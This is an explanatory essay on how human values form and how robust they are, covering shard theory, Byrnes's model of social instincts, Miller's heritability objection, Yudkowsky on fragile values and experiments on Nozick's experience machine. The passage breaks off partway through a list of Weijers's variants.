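# How Reliably Human Values Form, and How Robust They Are to Drugs, Sensory Cues and Change

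## What it means for a value to form reliably and to be robust

People come to love particular people, animals and places. A child loves their own grandmother, not old women in general, and a family mourns its own dog even when there are others of the same breed nearby. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* brings together studies showing that many owners regard their animals as family members or even as children. Genes build a body that finds warmth pleasant and pain bad, but they can't specify a particular grandmother or dog in advance. The child has to learn the grandmother's face and voice.

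Psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists ask how people learn values, how often that learning fails, and whether the resulting values survive drugs, misleading sights and smells, persuasion, illness and time. Their answers are hard to compare, partly because "reliable", "robust" and "value" can each mean several things.

### The terms

A value is something that a person cares about and is disposed to protect or pursue across many situations, which excludes whims. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who studies values across cultures, also requires that values apply across situations, and he uses this condition to separate them from attitudes, which usually concern a specific action, object or situation. He adds that values carry feeling, motivate action and serve as standards for choosing. In his usage, benevolence is a value, but love for a particular grandmother is not. *Schwartz Value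 Theory* describes ten broad types of value, including benevolence, security and power, as desirable goals that serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Explaining how people come to care about particular things requires the wider sense, in which a grandmother or a dog can also be a value.

Someone cares about a person or thing for its own sake when they want it to exist or do well, and not merely as a means to something else. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that the core of love is this kind of disinterested concern for the good of the loved person. *What can we learn about romantic love from Harry Frankfurt’s account* gives the contrasting example of Josie, who loves Jason for his money. She really cares about wealth, and Jason is a way of getting it. One sign of this is that she could replace him with another rich man without loss, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's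 *Love* (2005) records the common intuition that a loved person can't be replaced without loss. The same entry allows that a person can care about a dog for its own sake, but holds that this falls short of love between persons.

Attachment is a narrower concept. It is a lasting bond to a particular individual, shown by seeking that individual out and by distress at separation. *Attachment Goes to Court* (Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021), a consensus statement by some 70 attachment researchers, distinguishes the bond from its quality. A securely attached child expects the caregiver to be available when needed and takes comfort readily. An insecurely attached child is less confident that the caregiver will be available, but is still attached. Some insecure children seek the caregiver intensely and with some anger, so "weak attachment" describes them poorly.

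Concern for others means being moved by someone else's welfare, as distinct from needing that person for one's own comfort. A girl who scrapes her knee and runs to her grandmother shows attachment. She shows concern if her grandmother slips on the ice and she, though unhurt, is upset for her and fetches help. Evidence of attachment is not by itself evidence of concern, since an infant who screams when her grandmother leaves the room may have no thought of how her grandmother is doing.

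An innate drive is a response that genes build in, such as finding pain bad or warmth good. A learned value is one a person acquires during their lifetime, through experience acting on innate drives. *A Temperament-Attachment-Mentalization-Based (TAM) Theory of Personality and Its Disorders* treats attachment as having both innate and learned parts. It describes fear and distress at separation as innate, and the child's pattern of behaviour towards caregivers as learned mainly from repeated interactions with them.

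*The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) connects the long-standing dispute over what is innate and what is acquired with the quarrel between rationalists and empiricists. One modern proposal counts a trait as innate if it develops across widely varying environments. But this definition also covers things that everybody learns. Nearly every child learns that water is wet, and the genes need not carry that information. A value could likewise appear in almost every human being and still be learned afresh each time, so regularity alone does not show whether a value is innate or learned.

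### Four questions about one child

Reliability is how regularly a kind of value forms across people and upbringings. Robustness is how well a value, once formed, survives a given disturbance. Between them the two words take in at least four questions, which are easier to keep apart with the girl and her grandmother in view:

- Does the capacity to care about someone form in nearly every child?
- Does the caring settle on the same objects, so that children in the girl's position come to care about their grandmothers?
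- Does it last, so that she still cares at thirty, in another city?
- Does it withstand deliberate tampering, if somebody sets out to change her feeling with a drug or with lies about the old woman?

Forslund and colleagues report that almost all children form at least one attachment and most form several, so the capacity for attachment appears to be nearly universal. But children attach to whoever has been present and responsive enough, which in many households includes relatives other than the parents. If an aunt had brought the girl up, the girl would probably be attached to the aunt instead of the grandmother. Children also become attached to caregivers who reject or abuse them, so having the capacity doesn't guarantee that a child will attach to someone who treats them well.

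A second difficulty is that "the same objects" is ambiguous. It can mean that different children come to care about the same kinds of people, or that one child comes to care about the grandmother herself rather than something that usually comes with her, such as her voice or the comfort the girl gets from her. A survey of whom children love would help test the first meaning but not the second.

Agreement on what people care about also doesn't show that the caring lasts. All the children in a village may adore their grandmothers at five, and half of them may hardly phone them at twenty-five. Counting those who stopped caring requires first deciding what counts as stopping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether love has ended when a person loses the normal pattern of emotional concern during clinical depression. On Frankfurt's view, caring has less to do with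 how things make a person feel than with fairly stable motives that shape what the person prefers and does. A month of numbness therefore need not end a granddaughter's caring, and a questionnaire about her present feelings would be misleading if she filled it in during that month.

How long a value has lasted is also a poor guide to whether it would survive tampering. A bond may hold for decades because nothing ever threatened it. The girl's affection might survive her whole childhood and then give way within a year once a parent, in the middle of a family feud, starts telling her that her grandmother never wanted her. Or she might see through the lies at once and later drift away through neglect, without anyone interfering. A claim about robustness also has to specify the tampering, because a value that survives one evening's dose of a drug may not survive a year of daily use. It also matters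 whether the old feeling comes back when the disturbance stops.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose 98 of 100 children come to care deeply about some adult. For 40 of the 98, that adult is a grandmother, and 30 of those 40 still care about her at age 30. Someone then tries to turn ten of those 30 people against their grandmothers and succeeds with five. The capacity to care therefore forms in 98% of the children, settles on a grandmother in 41% of those who develop it, lasts in 75% of that group, and withstands the attempt in 50% of those tested. A researcher who recruited only 30-year-olds who still visit their grandmothers would unintentionally leave out everyone who never came to care about an adult, cared about a different one, or stopped caring.

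### The dispute of July 2022

In July 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that human values are "reliably produced by within-lifetime processes" in the brain, and that people usually attach these values to real objects such as dogs. Their argument was part of an exchange about human values among AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The argument starts from the fact that some people care about dogs and some care about diamonds, which Turner said he liked weakly. Something in each person's life caused them to care, so an explanation exists even if no one has found it yet. Turner did not accept "because evolution favoured it" as that explanation. Natural selection may explain why human brains learn the way they do, but it doesn't explain how a girl who spends her afternoons in a kitchen comes to care about the woman who cooks there.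 He and Pope were developing their own account of this process, called shard theory.

A commenter who took the essay's side granted that people differ wildly in how much they care about one another and about weaker creatures. "Reliably" is therefore best taken to describe a regular process that runs in each brain, with results that may differ a good deal from person to person. The essay gives no figure for how often this process leads to caring.

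Critics replied on several grounds:

- People alter social feeling with drugs. They take MDMA, the drug also known as ecstasy, to feel more love and empathy, and one commenter added that soldiers have taken drugs that make them readier to kill.
- The desire for diamonds is a product of marketing and monopoly. What buyers want, on this view, is a scarce symbol of wealth, and nobody values the crystal for its chemistry.
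- Values may attach only to mental representations. When an owner wants the dog to be happy, the object of the wanting may be the owner's current picture of the dog.
- Values look stable only because people have little power to change themselves. Observers then give the name "values" to whatever stays put, and with unlimited power of self-alteration those parts would change as well.

These objections concern different questions. The one about drugs is about tampering. The diamond case is about which objects people come to care about, and whether they care about them for their own sake. The objection about mental representations is also about objects, but in the sense of what a particular person's caring is directed at. The objection about limited power is about both whether values last and whether they withstand tampering. Its claim is that stability under ordinary conditions would not carry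 over if people could rewrite their own motives.

### What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

Theory can show that a process would be enough to produce caring, and it can rule out other candidates. For example, genes cannot contain a particular grandmother's face, which makes learning a more likely explanation for why a child loves her. But theory cannot establish how often such caring forms. Turner and Pope's argument from existence has the same limit. One girl who loves her grandmother proves that such love can form, but we cannot infer from her case how many children would come to love theirs.

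Estimates of how often children form a bond have to come from observing them, in ordinary families and in worse conditions, because it would be unethical to separate a child from her caregiver as an experiment. Observational evidence is weaker because families differ in many ways at once. In their consensus statement, Forslund and colleagues give an example from custody law. Lawyers and scholars have often cited one study as evidence that overnight stays with the non-resident parent harm young children. The study's stated conclusion was that such stays were associated with insecure attachment to the resident parent, but the difference in its data was not statistically significant, and conflict between the parents predicted insecurity better. Forslund and colleagues also warn courts against using group averages to infer what is true of an individual child. Even if 98 children in 100 form a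 bond, someone has to observe a particular child to learn whether she has.

Randomised trials separate a treatment's effects from other causes by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. If researchers randomly give half of a large group a drug and the other half a placebo, a clear difference between the halves is very probably due to the drug. This makes trials the most direct evidence on whether drugs can change values. But they cover only what researchers can try, typically a limited dose in consenting adults, with effects measured over hours, days or weeks. If a volunteer reports feeling warmer towards strangers that evening, researchers would still have to follow her into the next month to find out whether she then treats her grandmother any differently. When people can feel a drug working, many also guess which group they are in, and this can influence their answers.

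Experimenters can do things to animals that they are not allowed to do to people, such as separating young from their mothers or blocking one chemical signal in the brain to see whether a bond still forms. No other method gets as close to causes inside the brain. These experiments mostly measure attachment, in the sense of seeking and distress. An animal pressing against its partner does not show whether it wants the partner to do well for the partner's own sake. Applying a result to humans also requires further evidence from humans.

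Researchers can test whether values last by asking the same people the same questions years apart. They often report the result as rank-order stability, a correlation that shows how far people keep their position relative to one another. This correlation can be high even when values change a great deal. If every respondent rates family two points lower than ten years before, the order is unchanged and the correlation is a perfect 1. The average can also stay the same while individuals trade places, so a reader needs both figures. Surveys built on Schwartz's theory measure broad goals such as benevolence and tradition, so they can miss changes in how much someone cares about a particular person. A woman can rate benevolence as highly at thirty as she did at twenty while no longer caring much about the grandmother who helped raise her.

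## How evolution and learning could produce caring

Turner's complaint that natural selection does not explain how a particular girl comes to love her grandmother has a precedent in biology. Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, argued in 1963 that biologists have to explain both how a behaviour evolved and how it develops in the individual. They have made much more progress in explaining how behaviours evolved.

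### Why selection favours bonds

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene that disposes an animal to help its relatives will spread. The condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, is

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, and *b* is the number the relative can expect to gain. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene from a shared ancestor. For full siblings, *r* is 1/2.

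Suppose a girl in an ancestral population shares her food with her brother through a hungry winter, which lowers the number of children she can expect to have by 1 and raises his by 3. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 she loses, so genes that dispose sisters to share will spread. If the food raised his number by only 1.5, *rb* would be 0.75 and the same genes would decline. With a half-brother, *r* is 1/4, so even a gain of 3 gives only 0.75. Selection does not favour unconditional care even between parent and child, because the inequality can reverse if helping one child reduces the number of others the parent can expect to have by too much.

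The rule doesn't include feelings. A sister who can't bear to see her brother hungry and a sister who shares by reflex leave behind the same number of gene copies. The rule also assumes that a sister can tell who her brother is, but the cues that people and animals use for this can mislead them.

Some bonds fit the rule badly. An owner and a dog share no recent ancestor, so *r* is effectively zero. The rule explains the grandmother's care for the girl well, since *r* is 1/4 and a woman who can have no more children gives up little by feeding a grandchild, apart from the help she could have given to other relatives. The girl's care for her grandmother is harder to explain, because the grandmother will have no more children however well the girl treats her.

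John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, offered an explanation that fits the girl's side better. When he began publishing on attachment in 1958, many psychoanalysts and learning theorists held that a baby comes to love his mother because she feeds him. Bowlby argued that attachment is a system in its own right, which evolved to protect the young, chiefly from predators. When the caregiver gets too far away, or when the child is hurt, tired or frightened, the child cries, reaches out or follows until they are together again, and then goes back to playing.

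This would also explain why children become attached to caregivers who reject or abuse them. If the bond depended on kind treatment, some infants would have had nobody to run to when a predator appeared, and a harsh adult was probably better protection than none. But Bowlby's account is about attachment, and it doesn't explain why the girl would fetch help when her grandmother is the one in danger.

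### What genes cannot point to

Genes can lay out in advance a circuit that reads the senses. Nerve fibres from the eye end in much the same places in every human brain, so a circuit sitting on their path could respond to anything shaped roughly like a face and set off a pleasant reaction. Alex Turner accepted circuits of this sort. His argument of July 2022 concerned concepts, and it goes as follows:

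1. The brain learns its concepts from experience. No newborn has the concept of a grandmother, of money or of death.
2. Where and how a brain stores a concept depends on what that person has lived through.
3. A circuit that genes lay down beforehand has to connect to something in a predictable place.
4. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that fires when, and only when, the girl is thinking of her grandmother.
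5. People care about their families all the same, so simpler innate circuits, together with learning, must produce the caring.

Turner came to this through a problem in AI. An engineer who wants a system to value trees can't predict before training where in the network the concept of a tree will form.

On the second step, Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher with an interest in neuroscience, conceded that most people may well store their concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimetre. But he thought it unlikely that the same individual neurons would carry it in two different people, and young children who have not heard of death have no such neurons to find.

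The argument's third step is the easiest to challenge, because concepts might settle into a standard arrangement that would let a circuit look for "person" at a fixed distance from the visual areas. Turner replied that people born blind develop very different functional areas. Such a circuit would miss their concept of a person, yet blind people care about others. This rules out one mechanism, but Turner granted that evolution might have found another. He put the chance that genes can directly reach several interesting mental events at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3%.

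His critics proposed other ways for genes to shape motives. Animals had machinery for regulating hunger, temperature and mating long before they had large brains, and the brain senses the state of that machinery. Genes could attach motives to these internal signals as well as to sights and sounds. A crude detector could also pick out the right learned circuit early in life and then give way to it, which is one way to understand imprinting in newly hatched birds. Both proposals still need learning to supply the particular object. The argument therefore counts strongly against a ready-made grandmother detector, but does little to show how elaborate the innate signals might be.

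People often also point out that humans have around 25,000 genes and something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, far too few genes to specify each connection individually. But a short set of instructions can produce a large, orderly structure, so this difference doesn't show that learning produces all the order in the brain.

### Shard theory: from juice to a friend

Turner and Quintin Pope published their own account of the learning in September 2022. They assumed that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random, that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and that it also learns from reward. Reward here is a signal inside the brain that strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led up to it, so drinking juice can cause a reward, but the juice itself is not one.

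Their main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. She happens to grab the pouch and sip. An innate circuit detects sugar while she is hungry and releases a reward, which makes her more likely to repeat what she just did. After some repetitions, she reaches by reflex for any pouch in the middle of her view. She doesn't respond to juice behind her back, because she doesn't know it is there.

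Prediction gradually gives her a model of the room, including things out of sight. One day she knows that the pouch is behind her and happens to turn round. Seeing the pouch triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. This time the reward also strengthens her tendency to turn when she believes there is juice behind her. Later she can foresee the results of her movements, and she begins to choose those she expects to end in juice. Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of tendencies a "shard". A baby has many shards, which pull her towards different things, and a workable plan has to settle the competition between them. Otherwise she would keep turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult.

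What the baby comes to want depends largely on what the reward strengthens. She was thinking about the pouch, not her sugar-detecting circuit, which she knows nothing about. So the reward leads her to want juice rather than the reward itself.

The same process could work with a friend in place of the juice. Pope and Turner hypothesized that genes build a crude smile detector that triggers reward. Under this hypothesis, when two girls share a swing and one laughs, the other's brain strengthens the thoughts that came before the laugh, at first simple ones such as going over to the swing. As her model of the world improves, it comes to include the friend as a lasting person with her own moods, and "this will cheer her up" becomes one of the thoughts that precede a smile. Eventually she saves the friend a seat on the bus even with no smile in view.

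The theory implies that caring will be strongest in situations like those in which it formed. Turner noticed that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. He and Pope explained responses to Peter Singer's drowning child case the same way. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but far fewer would send the price of the shoes to save a distant one. In their view, people have mostly helped children face to face, so the tendency to help is strongest in that situation.

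But the baby wants to drink the juice without caring how it fares, whereas caring about a friend means wanting her to do well. If the girl's brain rewarded only company, she would learn to want company, which is closer to attachment than to concern. To explain concern, the theory has to rely on the smile detector and assume that learning gives credit to "she is happy" as well as to "she is smiling", even though smiles have other causes, such as tickling.

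Pope and Turner did not claim to have settled this. They thought friendships probably form somewhat differently from their sketch, and they set aside imitation and culture, through which children pick up many values. Turner began his answer with "I don't know" when a reader asked how the theory explains romantic jealousy.

Another worry is that explanations based on past rewards are too easy to invent. To show that their shard theory rules some things out, Pope and Turner made up the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid, and said that no plausible history of rewards would have this effect. A commenter suggested one in which people have learned to be timid in nature and sunflowers stand for nature. Explaining a familiar habit after the fact is therefore weak evidence for the theory. It would be stronger evidence if the theory could predict, from a record of a child's history, whom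 she would come to care about.

### Byrnes's model: from a cry to sympathy

Byrnes starts from much the same picture of the brain as shard theory. Turner said that the theory owes Byrnes an enormous amount and that he knew of no disagreement between them about neuroscience. But Byrnes gives the innate part a larger role, and he addresses caring directly.

The preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026, version of 27 May) sets out Byrnes's model. It divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part starts with random connections and learns everything a person understands about the world. Genes specify how the steering part works. It produces innate reactions and rewards but has no concept of, for example, a grandmother. Byrnes wants to explain how it could still react to a grandmother's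 pain.

When the girl's grandmother slips on the patch of ice and cries out, crude detectors in the steering part respond to the human voice, as others respond to a face or a touch. These detectors set off what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. The girl's attention jumps to her grandmother and, for a fraction of a second, leaves her own bodily feelings.

The girl's reaction depends on her own past falls. When she scraped her knee and attended to how it felt, her steering part produced a signal of displeasure while the concept of pain was active in her cortex. A group of neurons that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor learned to associate the concept with the signal. She also learned that people who are hurt cry out. Her grandmother's cry therefore activates her concept of pain, even though the girl isn't hurt herself, and the predictor responds.

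Because the social attention reflex is active at that moment, the steering part treats this response as information about somebody else. The predictor also stops learning whenever she is not attending to her own body. Otherwise it would soon learn that other people's falls don't injure her knees, and the connection would disappear.

The steering part then has to turn the information into a motive. Byrnes proposes an innate setting that runs from friend to enemy. When it is set to "friend", the other person's displeasure produces a negative reward and their pleasure a positive one. At "enemy" the effect reverses, and the same cry would please the girl. A third signal, bodily arousal, strengthens the reaction when an encounter feels important. The girl's grandmother counts as a friend and the fall is alarming, so the girl feels bad and has a strong motive to get help.

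That night the grandmother is in hospital and the girl is at home, with no face or voice to set off the detectors. But other predictors have learned that thoughts of her grandmother often come just before the detectors fire, and now the thought alone can start the reflex. Byrnes's 2025 essay *Social drives 1* uses the example of a spider to explain why this matters. If only the sight of a spider produced a bad signal, someone who disliked it could feel better by closing their eyes, and they would learn that an unseen spider is fine. The brain therefore also has to produce the bad signal in response to the belief that a spider is there. Similarly, the girl can stay concerned about her absent grandmother because thinking about her brings real rewards and punishments.

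The model also implies that sympathy will go wrong in particular ways. Sympathy gives the girl a reason to relieve her grandmother's pain, but also a reason to stop thinking about it. Byrnes says people may also escape the discomfort by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as hardly a person, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. He thinks people often keep paying attention to suffering partly because a related reward makes it pleasant to imagine others approving of their compassion. Sympathy can also attach to things that can't suffer, such as teddy bears.

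Byrnes's explanation of concern is more complete than shard theory's, but also more speculative. He says that his confidence falls as the argument proceeds, and he calls his examples of particular social instincts oversimplified at best. He can only guess which groups of cells would run the social attention reflex or store the friend-or-enemy setting. Much of the support for his model comes from the everyday experience he designed it to explain. The model shows one way a brain could produce sympathy, but only experiments on the cells involved could show that human brains do it that way.

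### Miller's objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised shard theory in the autumn of 2022 for treating the newborn mind as too close to a blank slate. He thought the inaccessibility argument rested on a misunderstanding of evolution. Genes build a spine, a heart and a retina without containing a picture of the finished organ, and no engineer could work out the organ from the genes. He thought genes could likewise build a brain that reliably comes to fear death, even if nobody can see how.

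His main evidence was heritability, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people, so a simple estimate is twice the difference between identical twins' correlation on a trait and fraternal twins' correlation. If identical twins correlated at 0.5 on a measure of how much they value tradition, and fraternal twins at 0.3, the estimate would be 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4.

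Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, that found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same household typically made little difference. He also reported moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values, and for personality traits connected with values, such as agreeableness. He noted that the heritability of some traits rises with age, giving figures for intelligence of about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. He argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience did the rest.

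These findings are evidence against the view that upbringing alone decides what people value, but they don't show that genes specify values directly. Turner's counterexample was mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is very unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra. Genes could affect how quickly a brain area learns or how its connections start out, and they could influence caring in the same way. A child whose brain produces a stronger reward when people smile, or who attends more readily to faces, may grow up with different values from another child with a rather similar childhood. Byrnes also explained how learning could make heritability rise with age. Adults choose their company, reading and surroundings more freely than small children do, and have had longer to find what suits their innate rewards.

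Heritability is also the wrong measure for something that nearly everybody has. Genes build feet, yet the heritability of the number of feet is close to zero, because most people who lack a foot lost it through accident or illness. If every child came to care about someone, twin studies would find no differences to explain. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they can't detect the effect of anything the whole culture shares.

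Such shared surroundings can produce very regular results. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Marshall Segall and colleagues tested the illusion on people from 16 societies in the 1960s. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. A psychologist who had tested only Americans could easily have concluded that the effect is built into human vision.

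Miller could accept that example, since he held that genes "offload" part of their work onto anything reliably present in each generation's environment, such as gravity. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but their growth isn't called learning. Babies nearly always have adults with faces and voices around them, which would help explain why caring forms so regularly, whether the process is called learning or growth.

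By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. Turner agreed that evolution had selected genes that tend to grow into minds with particular concerns, such as caring more about one's own group. He denied only that genes could build a circuit that responds exclusively to an abstract thought. Pope's rough starting guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait, including values. Researchers still disagree about how complex the innate part is. Shard theory requires only a few crude rewards, Byrnes's account requires a fairly intricate set of social signals, and Miller expects many specialised adaptations, such as those for jealousy and dealing with kin.

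### Complexity, fragility and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that human values are too complex for a short formula such as "maximise pleasure" to capture. He also argues that value is fragile, meaning that a small omission from the list of values can ruin the result. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever, and most people would regard that future as close to worthless.

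He also claims that nobody could have predicted human values just from knowing that natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of genes. Contraception is the standard example. Among early humans, sexual desire was enough to produce children. People today still have that desire, but they use contraception to prevent pregnancy. Few of them feel that they are betraying a goal, because they never cared about leaving copies of their genes.

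Pope answered, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make their brains reward actions for serving it. Evolution could only tie reward to things they sensed or thought about, such as sex and food. If he is right, contraception shows how far human values are from what selection favours, but it is little evidence about whether those values form dependably. For example, a couple can develop normal parental love for their one daughter even though they used contraception for ten years and passed on fewer genes than they could have.

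Pope and Yudkowsky could also agree more about complexity than their quarrel suggests. When Pope writes in *My Objections* that human value formation is "not that complex", he means the process, while Yudkowsky's claim is about the values it produces. A simple process can have complicated results when it runs for decades in a complicated world.

Unpredictability is a more serious challenge to Turner's argument from human beings. In a discussion of the essay *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, a commenter worried that if evolution ran again under similar pressures, it could produce creatures that survive just as well but have quite different values. Maximising what one set valued might then be terrible by another's standards. The reply was that the model concerns how values form in people, and that nobody was proposing to rerun evolution and hope for a good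 result.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different chances. The chance that a fresh run of evolution would produce anything like human love may be tiny. But evolution has already run, and every child inherits roughly the same innate equipment, so the chance that a child in an ordinary household will come to love somebody may be very high.

Still, the reply does not remove the worry about fragility. Turner himself considered it strictly harder to produce a mind that cares about a kind of real thing chosen in advance than one that cares about some kind of real thing. Ordinary human lives are good evidence that people come to care about real things, but parents who set out to raise a child to love chess or the family religion often fail.

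### What would tell the theories apart

Only an observation that is hard to explain under at least one of the three accounts can help decide between them. Heritability can't, because all three now predict it, and further examples of people loving their friends can't either.

Researchers could test Byrnes's account by silencing the circuit he proposes in a young mammal from birth. To find the circuit, he suggests starting from an innate detector, such as one for faces, and testing the groups of cells it connects to. If silencing the right group left food, warmth and company as pleasant as usual, then on his account the animal should still seek out its companions but should not learn to work to relieve their distress. If it learned to do so anyway, more general rewards would be enough to produce caring, as in the simpler versions of shard theory.

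Silencing the same cells in an adult would instead test whether learned concern lasts without the reaction that helped produce it. Byrnes holds that a learned desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, so concern for a friend should fade once the friend's pain no longer feels bad. Pope and Turner also expect rewards to keep shaping shards, but they add that people can protect what they care about by planning. For example, someone who foresaw that a pill would make them more relaxed about murder would refuse to take it. Similarly, a woman who lost her immediate reaction to other people's pain after a brain injury might keep visiting her grandmother because she still wants her grandmother to be well. If such patients kept their concern for years, with nothing else rewarding it, that would count against Byrnes's view.

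Neither side has said how long the fading should take, so a patient who still cares after two years could fit either theory. When a reader asked Byrnes whether months without seeing a human face would undo a person's sympathy, he declined to make a firm prediction, because learned concepts might drift much more slowly than that.

Miller's view could be tested by comparing children with different histories. If a specific response such as sexual jealousy appeared at puberty in much the same detailed form whatever a child had experienced or seen, that would favour a specialised adaptation over learning, whereas a form that varied with what the child had learned about partners and rivals would favour learning. People born blind offer a narrower test that needs no experiment. If caring depended mostly on a circuit for visible smiles, they should grow up caring less about others, unless voices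 and touch can serve the same function. Byrnes has the impression that their social intuitions are normal, which could be checked by carefully comparing how sighted and blind children respond to someone else's distress.

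## Whether people care about the world or about their own experiences

In Byrnes's model, the girl feels bad when her grandmother falls and is relieved when help arrives. A sceptic could say that relief was all she ever wanted. This is psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and want everything else as a means to these. A hedonist can agree that the girl really wants her grandmother to recover, just as a commuter really wants a train ticket. But if the view is true, nobody cares about a grandmother or a dog for their own sake.

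Psychological hedonism is a claim about motives. Hedonism about well-being is a separate view, that only pleasure is good for a person. Someone could hold either view without the other, since people may want things that do them no good. Most of the research on the experience machine, described below, was about well-being, which affects how much it shows about motives.

### Butler's argument and the gap in it

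Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, published the classic reply to psychological hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He pointed out that people get pleasure from obtaining a thing because they already want it. A neighbour who doesn't care whether the grandmother recovers gets no joy from the news that she has. The girl is overjoyed, so she must have wanted the recovery before she felt the joy. Butler concluded that people have desires for outside things as well as a general desire for their own happiness, and that happiness would have little to consist of without those desires for outside things.

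In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson point out a gap in this argument. Butler shows that a desire for the recovery comes before the pleasure, but he doesn't show where that desire came from. The girl might want her grandmother to be healthy because she believes this will give her pleasure. Her joy would still depend on an earlier desire for the recovery, but she would want the recovery only as a means to pleasure. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of lilac, also need no earlier desire.

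What a person wants is a separate question from how they came to want it. A man who took up gardening to impress his wife may now simply want the roses to grow. The baby in shard theory's juice example came to want juice without any thought of reward. So even if pleasure taught the girl to care, as a hedonist might say, it doesn't follow that pleasure is what she cares about.

Sober and Wilson thought that evolution gave a better reason to doubt hedonism. A parent motivated only by their own feelings will help a child in danger only if they notice the danger, feel distress, and expect that helping will end the distress. A parent who also wants the child to be safe has a second route to the same action. If each route worked 90% of the time and they failed independently, at least one would work 99% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99). Selection would then favour parents with both motives. The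 weak point is the assumption of independence, because both routes fail if the parent doesn't notice the danger.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers whether they would plug into a machine for life. Neuropsychologists would give them any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes on their brains. They would choose the experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and once inside they would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need them to stay out. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and he thought the refusal would show that something besides experience matters to them.

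He then imagined further machines to find out what that something was. One turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be. Another, the "result machine", brings about in the world any result that you would have produced. He thought people would still be dissatisfied, because they want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

In 1989 Nozick added a case that involves no machine. A man is happy because he believes that critics admire his work, his wife is faithful and his children love him. In fact the critics snicker behind his back, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few parents would wish such a life on their child, however pleasant it felt. The man enjoys these things because he thinks they are real, and Nozick writes that "he wants them to be so."

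For decades philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the machine. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, was the first to test a different version, in which people are already connected to it. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a visitor tells you that, because of a mistake, your whole life so far has been a computer program fed into your brain, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told one group of undergraduates nothing about their real lives, a second group that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

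In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers tested Nozick's wording and several variants on first-year students. His last variant concerns a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose between the machine and reality for good. Respondents had to ignore the effects on Boris's family, assume that the machine never fails, and say what would be best for Boris himself.

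Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed this story mainly so that Boris would be exactly as happy in reality as in the machine.

| Version | Respondents | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 wording | 79 | 84% |
| Reversed, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| Reversed, real life in prison | 24 | 13% |
| Reversed, real life as a millionaire in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
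| Boris, machine far more enjoyable | 77 | 45.5% |
| Boris, both lives equally enjoyable | 81 | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the 13% figure as the result of the reversed test, but it comes from the prison version alone. Nozick had said he was not asking whether the machine is better than a life of torture or something equally dire. Someone can value reality a good deal and still not want to spend decades in a cell. In the other two reversed versions, about half the students chose reality (54% and 50%, a difference of one student in groups of 24).

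### How much of the refusal is habit

De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. People who believe they live in reality want to stay there, and people who imagine they have always lived in a machine want to stay in it. He later suggested, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), that people may also refuse because they dislike risk.

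Weijers's variants give a rough idea of the size of the bias. Starting from Nozick's wording, he changed one group of features at a time, and his slides for a 2018 talk, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, set out the steps:

- Cleaning up the story, for instance by making the machine's experiences less predictable, raised acceptance by 16 percentage points.
- Asking about a stranger instead of the respondent raised it by another 12.
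- Telling respondents that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine raised it by a further 12.

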